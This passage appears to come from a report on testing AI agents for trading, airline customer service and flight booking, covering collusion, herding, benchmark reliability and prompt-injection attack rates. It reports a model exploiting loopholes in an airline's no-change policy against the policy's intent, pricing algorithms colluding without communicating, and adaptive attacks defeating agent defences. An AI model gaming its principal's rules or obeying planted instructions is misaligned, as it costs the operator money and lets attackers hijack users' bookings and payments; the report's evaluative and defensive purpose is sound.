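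A more practical objection is that Q-learning needs a very large number of rounds to train. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, found that a newer learning method can reach a collusive outcome within 50,000 rounds in a market with two identical firms. That is 137 years for a shop that changes its prices daily, but about 14 hours for a program that acts every second. However, learned punishments made a one-round price cut unprofitable in only 36% of Frick's simulations. High prices can appear without such punishments, so high profits alone don't prove that programs have learned to cooperate. A more direct test is to force one program to cut its price and see whether the other retaliates, as *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (2023) describes.

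The results may also depend on the settings. In the experiments by Dou and colleagues, all speculators use the same algorithm with identical settings. The researchers report collusion across a broad range of learning settings in the July 2025 version of their paper, and call identical algorithms "instrumental, though not necessary" in the March version. There they also argue that speculators are unlikely to adopt better algorithms, because their rivals would follow and everybody's profits would shrink. This seems doubtful, because by the same reasoning trading firms wouldn't compete on the quality of their software.

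Finally, the simulated markets are very simple. Goldstein argues that simulations with algorithms raise fewer doubts about realism than laboratory experiments with people. This is fair about the traders, because trading firms can use the same learning methods, whereas a student in a laboratory is a poor stand-in for a professional trader. But using algorithms doesn't make the market itself more realistic. The March version describes the study as qualitative and a "proof-of-concept", which seems the right way to read it.

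### Language models in simulated markets

Commercial language-model agents start with what they learned from text, including many finance textbooks and a lot of market gossip. They don't usually learn to trade through thousands of rounds of profit and loss. Researchers have therefore mostly tested whether they create price bubbles and follow the crowd, as people do.

In a classic laboratory experiment, people trade an asset whose fundamental value they can work out, and they often push the price far above that value before it crashes. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) reports that language models kept prices closer to the fundamental value and did not produce such large bubbles. By contrast, del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes (2025), in *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?*, found that models fell short of full rationality in ways that resembled people's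 behaviour. In their markets, each model's decision affects the price, which in turn affects what the other models do next. The different tasks may explain part of the disagreement, since it's easier to price an asset of known value sensibly than to forecast a price that depends on everyone else's forecasts.

Both studies found less variety among the models than among people. This matters because, under the correlation formula, traders who are individually more sensible but more alike can be better for their principals but worse for the market, especially when something outside their experience misleads them all at once.

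Lee (2026) presents a herding experiment that copies a study by Cipriani and Guarino with human participants. Each trader receives a private signal, white for good news about the asset or blue for bad news, and sees what earlier traders did. A trader who relies on the signal buys on white and sells on blue. Hansen, in slides on the same design, defines herding as following the majority of earlier trades.

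In one version of the experiment, the price always reflects the information in earlier trades, so traders gain nothing by copying them. In another, traders know there is a 95% probability that an earlier trade came from an informed trader, while the market maker puts the probability at about 14%. The price therefore adjusts too slowly, and copying earlier trades can be profitable.

The models relied mainly on their private signals and made more rational decisions than people. However, explicit instructions to maximise profit could lead them to herd when herding was profitable. This matters for consumer products because an investor is quite likely to tell a trading agent to make as much money as possible. A test with neutral instructions could therefore make an agent look less prone to herding than it will be in use.

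The experiment used four models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, all much older than those Robinhood now offers. It also averaged the four models' responses and treated the result as a single trader, which hides how much the models differ. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) is better designed for studying correlation. It compares markets where every trader runs the same model with markets that mix models, and measures how far the traders' portfolios diverge over 20 rounds. A broker deciding whether to offer one model or several needs this kind of comparison.

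### Central banks and market stress

Central banks worry that herding could turn a bad day in the markets into a crisis. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee watches for risks to the whole financial system. One of its members, Jonathan Hall, warned in May 2024 that AI trading agents could collude undetected or make markets more volatile, according to Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?*. In April 2025 the committee made AI in financial markets one of four areas to monitor. That October, Hall told members of Parliament that the Bank saw no systemic risk from it at the time, according to Commons in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*.

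The Bank's statements in 2026 were more urgent, though still conditional. Breeden, its deputy governor for financial stability, wrote in a letter to Parliament dated 1 April that financial firms had not yet adopted AI agents in a way that endangered the system, but that the risks could grow rapidly (*Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, 2026). In a June speech, *Agents of change* (2026), she added that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research. She said that if agents respond similarly to the same triggers, they could amplify volatility in a period of stress.

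Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that in November the committee examined what happens when many agents respond to similar information or interact across institutions. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) noted that recent incidents had shown how difficult it is to control both single agents and groups of them, and linked this to growing cyber and operational risks. None of these statements claims that AI agents have already caused a market crisis. They focus on financial firms, whereas Robinhood's agents trade for private investors, whose accounts are small but may be numerous.

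One safeguard Breeden suggested is a market-wide kill switch that would limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. This could break a spiral of selling, but a full stop would also prevent investors who urgently need cash from selling. Another is to build public policy objectives into the agents. An agent that delayed a sale to protect the market would be acting against the interests of its investor, while investors using agents without such objectives sold first. A rule that applies to all agents avoids this problem, which is a good reason to put such limits in the exchange's or broker's systems.

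The Bank of England is also working on better simulations with the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) and Germany's Bundesbank. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) places language models in a simulated market as portfolio managers. Its aims include comparing them with rule-based traders, finding out what makes their behaviour correlated, and examining whether they amplify stress. If the researchers can identify which features of an agent cause herding, assessors could test a single agent for them before anyone deploys thousands of copies.

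### From simulated to real markets

A simulation can show that a mechanism is possible, but not how often it occurs in real markets. In simulations by Calvano and Dou, programs arrived at collusive profits without communicating, so an assessor can't dismiss the risk because a firm's agents have no way to exchange messages. Frick's 36% is a share of simulations of one artificial market, not the probability that two real trading firms will collude. The real frequency depends on which methods firms use, how much money the agents control, what instructions they receive and how other traders react.

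Goldstein notes that a lack of data holds back empirical work. A broker, however, could measure correlation among its own customers' agents. If V is the variance of their total order flow, rearranging the earlier formula gives

ρ = (V / Nσ² − 1) / (N − 1).

Robinhood can see every order that agents place in its accounts, so it could track this number and compare it with the same figure for customers who trade by hand. A high value could simply mean that the agents all reacted correctly to the same news. Shared errors would be a more plausible explanation if the agents' trades were much more alike than those of human customers on the same days, and prices repeatedly reversed after the agents traded. Robinhood would still see only its own part of the market, while agents at other brokers may run the same models.

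## Tests of how well each agent does its task

An assessor can estimate how often an agent makes mistakes by testing it on tasks with known right answers. Researchers have done this most thoroughly for customer service agents, because a written policy usually determines the right answer. A flight booking also has a right answer once the traveller's wishes are clear. In trading, the right answer is harder to establish because a decision can make or lose money whether or not it was sensible. Testers therefore mostly measure profit, which reveals much less about errors.

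### A simulated airline and its customers

The standard test for service agents is τ-bench (pronounced "tau-bench"). Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) developed it at Sierra, a company that sells customer service agents. It has 115 tasks set at an online shop and 50 at an airline.

In each task, a second language model plays the customer. It receives an instruction, hidden from the agent, describing who the customer is and what she wants, and it improvises the wording. The agent receives the company's policy and a set of tools for reading and changing a database of invented customers and reservations. The tools enforce some rules themselves, for example by rejecting a payment method that isn't in the customer's profile. Other rules exist only in the policy. For example, the airline's booking tool accepts any number of paid bags, so the agent has to work out the free allowance from the passenger's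 membership tier and cabin.

In one airline task, a customer wants to fly to San Francisco instead of Los Angeles. She has a basic economy ticket, the cheapest and most restricted kind, which the policy doesn't allow her to change. However, she bought it less than 24 hours ago and can still cancel, so the agent offers to cancel the ticket and book a new one. She decides to cancel without rebooking.

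When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the one that the correct actions would have produced. It also checks that the agent's messages contain any figures the customer needed. The agent gets credit only if both are right. This makes scoring fast and avoids disputes about whether a conversation was helpful. But Yao and colleagues point out that an agent can break the policy and still pass, for instance by returning an item before the customer has confirmed.

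GPT-4o, the best model in 2024, solved 61% of the shop tasks and 35% of the airline tasks. When the researchers removed the written policy, its score fell by about 4 points on the shop tasks and 22 points on the airline tasks. Apparently, a model can guess many of a shop's rules from common sense but has to read and apply an airline's. An operator should therefore test an agent on the operator's own policy, because a good score on a different policy may come largely from guessing.

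Yao and colleagues also examined 36 failures at the shop. In a third of them, the agent chose the right tool but filled in a wrong detail, such as the wrong item. In 25% it took the wrong kind of action, in 22% it gave the customer wrong information or left some out, and in 19% it finished only part of the request. An approval step could catch many of the wrong details if the customer reads what she is approving. It would do little about wrong information, because the customer relies on that information to decide whether to approve.

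### Getting it right every time

Yao and colleagues introduced a measure of reliability called pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k independent attempts at the same task. Suppose a tester runs a task n times and the agent succeeds c times. The estimate for that task is

C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. The fraction is the share of those possible groups that contain only successes. The tester calculates it for every task and takes the mean.

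For example, an agent that succeeds in 6 of 8 attempts has a success rate of 75%. There are 70 ways to choose four of the eight attempts, and 15 of them contain no failure, so pass^4 is 15/70, or 21%. (Raising 75% to the fourth power gives 32%, but with few attempts that method is too generous on average.)

Two agents with the same average can differ widely on this measure. An agent that always solves three quarters of the tasks and never solves the rest has a pass^4 of 75%, while one that solves every task in 6 of 8 attempts has a pass^4 of 21%. The first agent is much easier to make safe, because the operator can find out which requests it gets wrong and send them to employees. GPT-4o was closer to the second. Its pass^8 at the shop was below 25%, though it solved 61% of the tasks on average.

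How much repetition matters depends on the agent. A traveller who books two trips a year mainly cares about the success rate of a single attempt. A trading agent with a standing instruction repeats its task on about 250 trading days a year. If it has a 99% chance of handling each day correctly, and the days are independent, its chance of a year without a mistake is 0.99²⁵⁰, or about 8%. An airline also has reason to care about reliability because two passengers with identical tickets may compare the answers they got.

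### Later versions and their scores

τ²-bench followed in June 2025. It added technical support for phones, where the customer has tools too, for example to switch airplane mode off. The agent therefore has to explain the steps to somebody else as well as work out what they are. systems-analysis.ru's *Τ-bench* describes a check of 100 airline conversations from the τ²-bench study. The simulated customer made at least one mistake in 47% of them and a mistake critical to the task in 13%, so some of the failures in these scores aren't the agent's fault.

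Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench* describes a third version of the test, released in March 2026, which corrected many of the older tasks and added spoken conversations and tasks set at a bank. The bank's policies are spread over 698 documents, and according to Sierra a task requires information from 18.6 of them on average. GPT-5.2 solved about 25% of the bank tasks, the best result at the time. Even when the testers gave models the right documents, the best score was only 40%, so finding the rules was only part of the difficulty. The bank tasks are probably closer to what a real airline's agent does than the original test, where the whole policy fits into the model's instructions.

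In the spoken version, the simulated callers have accents and interrupt, and the calls have background noise and bad connections. The best score by a voice agent rose from 30% in August 2025 to 67% in April 2026, according to Sierra's *𝜏-voice*, compared with about 85% for the best text agents on the same tasks. In a typical failure, the agent mishears a letter in a name or email address and can't confirm who the caller is.

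Anthropic and OpenRouter also report text scores. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.5 and published the results in November 2025 in the model's system card, a report on its abilities and safety. OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests on to many companies' models, runs the airline tasks continuously and publishes a table of scores in its *τ²-Bench*.

| Test | High score | Model | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
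| Shop | 88.9% | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Anthropic |
| Phone support | 98.2% | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Anthropic |
| Airline | 80.0% | GPT-5.1, November 2026 | OpenRouter |
| Bank | about 25% | GPT-5.2, March 2026 | Sierra |
| Voice | 67% | Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0, April 2026 | Sierra |

These scores depend heavily on the tester's setup. Claude Opus 4.5 got about 70% on the original airline tasks and 87.8% on a version that Anthropic corrected, while OpenRouter scored it at 77.0% in October 2026. Testers can use different tasks and different models to play the customer.

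The order at the top of OpenRouter's table also means little, because the first ten entries lie within two points of each other and repeated runs of a single model often vary by more than that. Much newer models don't score higher. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, got 68.0% in the October table. Its lower score is weak evidence that it is a worse service agent than GPT-5.1, because OpenRouter uses this test to compare the companies that host models and says it is poorly suited to ranking the models' abilities.

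In one of OpenRouter's worked examples, a customer asks to cancel a ticket that the policy doesn't allow anyone to cancel. A small older model, GPT-4o mini, refused in one run and passed. In another run it cancelled the ticket, promised a $208 refund and failed. The test correctly showed that the model was unreliable. However, an agent that refused every request, or transferred every customer to an employee, would protect the airline's money but be useless to passengers. It would still have passed this task, because the test only checks that nothing in the database has changed.

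### Faulty answers and uneven reliability

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cuadron and colleagues found errors in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks in 2025. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University therefore used only the other 26. The *Benchmark* page of Princeton's online HAL leaderboard lists typical errors. Some answer keys contained wrong passenger details or required cancellations that the policy forbids, and some tasks involved dates that had already passed.

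An agent that solved all 26 sound tasks and failed all the faulty ones would have scored 52%. The highest accuracy among the agents that Princeton HAL lists is 58.8% on the full set and 83.1% on the sound tasks. Much of the agents' apparent failure was therefore due to errors in the test. These errors also distorted the results on confidence, because an agent that was confident and right looked overconfident when the answer key was wrong.

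Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models and ran each task five times. They also reworded the instructions, changed the format of the tools' data and made some tool calls fail on purpose. To measure how consistently an agent gets the same result, they used

consistency = mean over tasks of (2p − 1)²,

where p is the agent's success rate on a task. A task counts as 1 if the agent succeeds in all five runs or fails in all five. Four successes out of five give (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36, and three give only 0.04. The measure thus rewards predictable failure as much as predictable success, which makes sense only if somebody uses the prediction.

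Among the 13 agents that Princeton HAL lists for the sound tasks, consistency ranged from 0.31 to 0.77. The most accurate agent was also the most consistent, but an agent with 78.5% accuracy scored only 0.50 for consistency. Another agent with 32.1% accuracy scored 0.69, mainly because it failed many tasks every time. Rabanser and colleagues found that over 24 months of new models, reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, a test of general assistants.

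The models handled tool failures well but were more sensitive to rewording. This is a problem for a service agent because customers phrase the same request in many ways. An airline could test for it cheaply by rewriting each of a few hundred real requests several times and checking whether the outcome changes.

The researchers also asked a language model to judge whether the agents had made unauthorised changes, charged or refunded the wrong amount, skipped the identity check or helped a customer get around the policy. On the 26 sound tasks, the agents on the leaderboard avoided all four violations in 67% to 99% of cases, and the most recent models did best. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model.

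At 99% compliance, an airline that handles a million conversations a year would still have about 10,000 with violations, which could be expensive. Violations could be rarer in everyday use, because the test's requests are probably trickier than most real ones, but only observing deployed agents can confirm that. Assessors also have to count excessive refunds and excessive charges separately, because the airline loses money on refunds and customers lose money on charges.

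Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent which succeeds at 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system. By that standard, the same model could be good enough to book flights for Booked AI, where the traveller confirmed the flight, but not to cancel trips for Delta without an employee's approval. Their results come from only 26 tasks, so a single task changes an agent's accuracy by almost 4 points, and they used only one way of connecting the models to the tools. The results are therefore better evidence that accuracy and reliability differ than of how reliable any product is.

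### A way around the no-change rule

Claude Opus 4.5 failed some airline tasks by finding solutions that the test's designers had not expected. In an example from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, a distressed customer with a basic economy ticket wants to fly two days later than booked. Under the policy, basic economy tickets cannot be modified, but every passenger can change cabin, and passengers in higher cabins can change flights. The model therefore proposed to upgrade him first and then move his flights. It noted that this would cost more and called it "a legitimate path within the policy". The test counted this as a failure because the correct response in its answer key was to refuse.

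Anthropic's system card describes a second route, in which the model cancelled a basic economy ticket and booked a new one, reasoning that this wasn't a modification. It appeared to do so out of sympathy for the customers. In one case, a customer needed to reschedule a trip after a death in the family, and the model wrote in its reasoning, "This is heartbreaking".

Anthropic's launch announcement presents the upgrade as insightful problem-solving. But its system card says the model followed the letter of the policy rather than its spirit, and reached an outcome the policy was designed to prevent.

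Whether the model failed depends on whom it was working for. As a service agent, it worked for the airline, which sells basic economy cheaply because those passengers give up the right to change flights. Suppose the upgrade costs $70. If the passenger pays it and stays in the higher cabin, the airline has sold him a more flexible ticket at its own price, and may welcome the sale. But according to the system card, the model could also move the passenger back to basic economy afterwards. If the airline then refunds the $70, the model has failed the airline even though each step is allowed, because the no-change rule no longer restricts anyone who asks and the price difference between the two tickets loses much of its purpose.

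The same actions can deserve a good mark for one agent and a bad mark for another. A booking assistant that found the same route for a traveller would have done its job well, provided it asked before spending the $70. A tester would have to mark it down if it gave up after the first refusal.

A service agent should sometimes look for a way around a rule. In the San Francisco example from the original τ-bench, the correct answer is to offer to cancel and rebook within 24 hours. An agent that simply refused would have withheld an option that the airline allows. But the airline may accept some workarounds and have overlooked others, and the agent can't tell which are which unless the policy makes the difference clear.

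Anthropic found that the model stopped using the loopholes when the policy stated that the airline wanted to prevent any path to a modification. This suggests that the model had misjudged the airline's intentions rather than put the customer's wishes above them. But an airline can only close the loopholes it knows about. Because one configuration serves every customer, a single overlooked combination of rules could cost the airline money many times before anyone notices. Testers can look for such combinations by reading the conversations that the scoring program marks as failures.

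Anthropic advised against using the original airline tasks to compare models or to measure how well they follow policy. The corrections in τ³-bench closed some of the loopholes, according to systems-analysis.ru, and the full set of corrections raised airline scores by 14 to 20 points in the models Sierra retested.

### Booking the right flight

The airline tasks in τ-bench include new bookings, so they test some of the skills a booking assistant needs. In one of OpenRouter's examples, the agent has to book the cheapest business-class round trip and split the payment between gift cards, a certificate and a credit card. GPT-4o mini entered amounts that didn't add up to the price, and when the tool rejected them, it repeated the same request dozens of times until it reached the limit of 200 steps. An agent that did this with a real seller could miss the fare or trigger a fraud check.

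A service agent deals with one airline's tidy database, but a booking assistant has to compare many sellers, often through websites designed for people, and first has to turn a vague wish into a plan. TravelPlanner, a benchmark from 2024, tests the planning. Each task is to plan a trip of several days that fits a budget and other conditions, and a plan passes only if it meets all of them. GPT-4 produced a passing plan in 0.6% of cases. That model is long outdated, so the figure is weak evidence about today's products. Counting only complete successes still suits bookings well, because a trip with the right hotel but a flight on the wrong day is a failure.

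Tests of actual booking are less common and are often run by companies that sell the agents. AUI, which makes the conversational agent Apollo-1, reports that Apollo-1 succeeded in 83% of 111 live flight-booking chats, compared with 22% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. AUI was testing its own product against a small, older model, so this is weak evidence that Apollo-1 is good at booking, but it does suggest that results on live websites can vary a lot between agents.

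The travel magazine Afar published a small independent trial in November 2026. Its reporter asked Google's Gemini agent for a nonstop flight from any airport near Washington, D.C., to Cancún, with fixed dates and baggage requirements. The agent clicked through dozens of pages and took 21 minutes to find a JetBlue flight for $767. Google's AI Mode, which searches but doesn't book, took less than ten seconds to find a fare $138 lower. Meta's Muse agent found the same fare in three minutes and offered to book it.

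The search shows that an agent can complete its task and still serve the traveller badly, though a single search can't show which product is better, especially as fares change from minute to minute. The Gemini agent stopped for confirmation before buying, as it should, but the reporter knew about the cheaper fare only because of the second search. A traveller who sees only one flight, at $767, has no reason to refuse it. Tests of booking agents should therefore check that the ticket matches the request and compare its price with the best fare available at that moment.

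Comparing flights by price alone can mislead. One of Muse's options had a tight layover, which a traveller who wants a nonstop flight would not accept at any discount. The listed fare may also exclude baggage. A $310 ticket with a bag fee of $45 each way costs $400, more than a $370 ticket that includes the bag.

Afar's article warns of several such errors, although none of them spoiled the trial itself. Each calls for its own test:

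| Failure | Example | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong date | Ixigo's assistant offered flights a week before the festival | Give the date indirectly, such as "the day before the conference" |
| Wrong airport | LAN (Lansing, Michigan) instead of LAX (Los Angeles) | Use similar codes and cities with several airports |
| Missed baggage | The lowest fare doesn't include the traveller's bag | Compare total prices, including fees |
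| Expired fare | The price rises while the agent is working | Raise the fare before payment and see whether the agent asks again |

A confirmation step protects travellers against some of these failures better than others. Most people will notice the wrong city when they read a summary, and many will notice the wrong date. They are less likely to notice a missing bag, because the summary may not mention bags. A tester can measure this by planting errors in the summaries and counting how many of them real users catch.

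Small error rates also add up within one booking. If an agent has a 99% chance of getting each of the date, airport, passenger name, baggage, fare conditions and price right, and the errors are independent, it has a 94% chance (0.99⁶) of getting the whole booking right. About one booking in 17 would contain an error.

### Backtests of trading agents

Testers usually begin with a backtest, which runs a trading strategy on past prices and calculates what it would have earned. In an afternoon, a tester can simulate ten years of trading, including crashes of a kind that may not recur for years, without risking any money.

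A backtest is unreliable if information from after the simulated date leaks into it. In a traditional program, this happens when a rule uses a day's closing price to decide on a purchase that morning, an error that a careful programmer can find and remove. Leaks are harder to remove from a language model because they come from its training data. A model trained on text written up to the end of 2025 may have learned which shares rose in 2024. If it buys those shares in a backtest for 2024, it may be using that information rather than analysing the companies.

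Hiding the company's name and the date only partly helps, since a model may recognise a company from its figures. Testing on a period after the model's training data ends is safer, but leaves only a few months of prices for a new model. Even then, the agent may have a search tool that returns articles published after the date being tested.

Leakage also affects tests of service agents. In December 2025, Princeton removed an agent from its airline leaderboard because the worked examples in the agent's instructions included tasks from the test, according to Princeton HAL's *TAU-bench Airline*. Anyone who reads those instructions can find the leak, but in a test of a trading agent it may be hidden in what the model has learned.

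Picking the best of many strategies after testing them causes another error. Suppose a developer tries 20 unrelated strategies that have no merit, and their yearly returns vary around zero with a standard deviation of 20%. The best of them will gain about 37% on average. If the developer publishes only that one, it will seem to work. An assessor should ask how many versions the developer tried before choosing the one in the report.

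Most backtests also assume the agent could have traded at the recorded prices without moving them. This is reasonable for one small account, but not when thousands of customers' agents send the same order.

### Returns, risk and drawdown

Since higher risk can produce higher profits, testers commonly report the Sharpe ratio:

Sharpe ratio = (average return − risk-free return) / standard deviation of returns.

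The risk-free return is what the investor could earn safely, for example on short-term government debt. If safe debt pays 4% a year, an agent that earns 12% a year with a standard deviation of 16% has a Sharpe ratio of 0.5.

Maximum drawdown is the largest percentage fall from a peak to a later low. If an account grows from $10,000 to $14,000, drops to $9,100 and recovers to $15,000, the investor gains 50%, but the maximum drawdown is 35% because the account lost $4,900 of its $14,000. Drawdown matters to anyone who might need the money while the account is down, or who would panic and switch the agent off near the low.

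The Sharpe ratio and drawdown can both make a dangerous agent look safe. For example, a strategy that gains 2% in 97% of months and loses 70% in the other 3% loses about 0.16% a month on average. Yet it has a 69% chance of getting through a year without a bad month. In such a year, its drawdown would be zero and its Sharpe ratio would be enormous, because its returns never varied. Some real trading strategies follow this pattern, such as selling insurance against a market crash, which brings in steady income until a crash causes a large loss.

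### Contests with real money

Live trading eliminates leakage because nobody knows future prices. In October 2025, the company Nof1 gave six language models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency futures in a contest called Alpha Arena. The models received the same instructions and market data and traded for about two and a half weeks. Qwen3 Max gained about 22% and DeepSeek's model about 5%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost about 31%, Grok 4 about 45%, Gemini 2.5 Pro about 57% and GPT-5 about 63%.

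Four models lost almost a third or more of their money in less than a month, which a cautious investor would consider unacceptable whatever the cause. The ranking is much less informative than these losses, because luck could easily explain Qwen's victory. If six traders have equal skill and their results follow a bell curve, the best of them will on average finish about 1.3 standard deviations above the group's mean, and Qwen finished about 1.5 above it. Each model also had only one run, so the contest can't show whether a model would have made the same decisions twice.

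LiveTradeBench, also from late 2025, compared more models over a longer time. It ran 21 models for 50 days on current prices for US shares and for contracts on prediction markets, where people bet on events. Models with high ratings on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers, did not necessarily trade better, so the best general assistant may not be the best trader. But 50 days cover only one set of market conditions, and all of these models have since had successors.

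It can take a century of returns to confirm that a trading agent's advantage of 4 percentage points a year is skill rather than luck, and a single month of returns is almost useless. The standard error of a yearly Sharpe ratio measured over T years is roughly 1/√T. Suppose an agent earns 3% more than the risk-free return in a month, and its monthly returns have a standard deviation of 6%. Its yearly Sharpe ratio is about 1.7, which is excellent, but the standard error after one month is about 3.5.

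Proof that a trading agent is skilful would not show that it is safe. An agent can make a profit in a month when it buys shares in the wrong company or places the same order twice. If the price happens to rise, a contest that ranks agents by their returns rewards these mistakes.

A tester can use the method of τ-bench to count mistakes of this kind. An instruction such as "buy $200 of Ford if it falls 2% today" has one correct outcome, so a program can compare the agent's final positions and orders with it. The tester can add difficulties such as a stock split, a missing price or a partly filled order, and repeat each task to estimate pass^k. The three models offered in Robinhood's app solved between 67% and 77% of the airline tasks in OpenRouter's October table. Share orders are often simpler than airline policies, so these models may do much better with them, but confirming this would require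 a test on orders.

Vague instructions such as "grow my savings carefully" have no single correct outcome, so the tester could give the agent the same market data and the same account 20 times and record what it buys, how much of the money it invests and how much its choices vary. If it puts 10% of the account into one company's shares in most runs but 80% in two of them, the investor learns that the agent sometimes takes much more risk than usual, without waiting to see whether the shares go up.

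## Tests with hostile inputs

Each kind of agent is exposed to different people who gain from its mistakes. A booking agent reads web pages written by strangers, which may contain planted instructions. A service agent talks to customers, who may lie about who they are or what the company owes them. A trading agent reads news and social media, where someone who has bet on a share can profit by spreading a false story about it.

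A prompt injection plants instructions meant to make the agent stop following its principal. A false story gives the agent bad evidence while it still follows its principal, so a filter that looks for instructions may stop the injection but miss the story. A lying customer may need neither technique, because a service agent's job is to listen to requests and grant many of them.

### Planted instructions on web pages

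Testers usually measure the attack success rate, the share of attacks after which the agent does what the attacker wanted. Some count each attempt separately, while others count scenarios in which at least one attempt worked, which usually gives a higher figure.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gives both figures for models using a web browser. Professional testers attacked each model in 129 simulated environments, with 10 attempts in each, and a program checked whether each attack had worked. The models were tested first on their own and then in "auto mode", which adds two safeguards. One checks incoming text for planted instructions before the model acts on it, and the other blocks dangerous tool calls.

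| Model | Successful attempts, model alone | Environments breached, model alone | Environments breached, auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 1 of 129 |
| Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Opus 5 | 3.7% | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.9% | 9 of 129 | 0 of 129 |

The safeguards made more difference than the choice of model. However, they are part of Anthropic's products, so a company that builds a booking agent directly on one of these models may have to add its own safeguards. Zero breaches in 129 environments also does not rule out a real risk. If attacks could breach 2.3% of all such environments, a sample of 129 would still contain no breach about 5% of the time.

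Anthropic also compared its models with rivals' on 1,130 attacks from a public competition run by the security firm Gray Swan. The attacks aimed at irreversible harm, such as unintended payments or the theft of private data. Within 15 attempts, an attacker succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases, Opus 4.8 in 5.5%, Meta's Muse Spark in 16.5% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 20.0%. The rate for GPT-5.6 Luna, from the same family as Sol, was 43.9%. These figures don't apply to the newer GPT-6 versions of Sol and Luna that Robinhood's app offers, but a gap that wide is a good reason to test each model a customer can choose.

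Assessors can't always find published results for prompt injection tests. VentureBeat found in June 2026 that OpenAI had published a single score for GPT-5.5, based on known attacks through connected services, and that Google had published none for its Gemini 3 models.

### Attackers that adapt

A test with a fixed list of attacks can greatly understate the risk, because a real attacker who fails can try something else. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) measured the difference on 1,024 tasks with seven models. The original attacks succeeded on 0.5% to 4% of tasks. When the testers allowed up to 64 attempts per task and revised the attack in response to the agent's behaviour, the success rate rose to 31% against Sonnet 5, 65% against GPT-5.5 and between 79% and 95% against the other five.

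The fixed attacks succeeded four times as often against Sonnet 5 as against GPT-5.5, yet Sonnet 5 was much harder to break once the attacker adapted. They therefore ranked the two strongest models in the wrong order. Sonnet 5's 31% is far above the 7% of environments that testers breached in Anthropic's browser test. The two tests used different attacks and numbers of attempts, so neither figure is the model's true rate.

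*BrowseSafe++* separates attacks that only change the agent's answer from attacks that make it change something in an application. The first kind succeeded 41% of the time against Sonnet 5 and 81% against GPT-5.5. The second kind succeeded 8% of the time against Sonnet 5 and 29% against GPT-5.5. If booking agents behave similarly, it is easier to make an agent recommend a bad flight than to make it buy one. An approval step can block the purchase but does little to prevent the bad recommendation.

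Add-on defences also weaken when attackers adapt. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) tested about ten defences on each of two agents, using attacks that appear on the screen, such as pop-ups. Against a defence called SnapGuard, the success rate on one agent rose from 16% to 81% when the attacker adapted. The average over all defences was about 92%. Defences did better in situations their designers had prepared for. One that shows the agent examples of refusing to enter login details held the rate on login pages to 47%, which is still far too high for an agent that holds a traveller's passwords.

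Developers can also retrain a model on attacks that have worked. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers retrained a small model, Qwen3-4B, separately on successful attacks from two automated tools, 7,132 from one and 4,282 from the other. When tested on new attacks, the model trained on the larger set was fooled in up to 19 of 40 difficult tasks, and the model trained on the smaller set in up to 11. Luck could explain a gap of eight tasks, but the same pattern appeared in three of the four setups. The researchers attribute it to repetition, because the tools tended to reword a trick that had already worked. Knowing that a supplier tested its agent against thousands of attacks is therefore of little use without knowing how many different techniques they included.

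The same researchers built PIPETTE, a training method that rewards the attacking tool for finding new techniques and teaches the agent to check that each action serves the user's request before taking it. They tested it on AgentDojo, a public set of everyday tasks that includes travel and banking. Ready-made attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time, but attackers who rewrote their attacks about 250 times succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 difficult tasks. This is a large improvement, but the remaining failures are consistent with OpenAI's admission in December 2025, reported in The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, that developers may never fully solve prompt injection.

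### What a 1% success rate means

Suppose an attack succeeds on 1% of the hostile pages an agent reads. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success over 100 hostile pages is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63%.

An attack success rate near 1% is realistic for a browser agent with safeguards. In November 2025, Anthropic reported a rate of 8.0% for Claude Opus 4.5 alone and 1.4% with new safeguards.

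For an ordinary traveller, 63% is much too high, because most pages aren't hostile. If a share h of pages is hostile and an attack on such a page succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success over n pages is

1 − (1 − hp)ⁿ.

With one hostile page in 1,000, a p of 1% and 100 pages per booking, the chance that a booking is hijacked is about 0.1%. One traveller may find that acceptable, but a company that handles a million bookings a year should expect about 1,000 of them to be hijacked.

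The estimate is too low if attackers adapt. They can open an account with the same booking service, test attacks on its agent and publish only the ones that work. If this raises p to 30%, the chance per booking rises to about 3%, and the company should expect about 30,000 hijacked bookings. Attackers can also raise h by placing their pages where agents are likely to look, such as in search results for popular routes.

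Repeated attempts are probably not independent of one another either. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, Gray Swan's strongest attacks succeeded against that model 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If the attempts were independent, the rates would have been 38% with ten and 99% with 100. VentureBeat reports a similar pattern for Opus 4.6 operating a computer through its screen. Attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% with 200, although 200 independent attempts would have made success practically certain.

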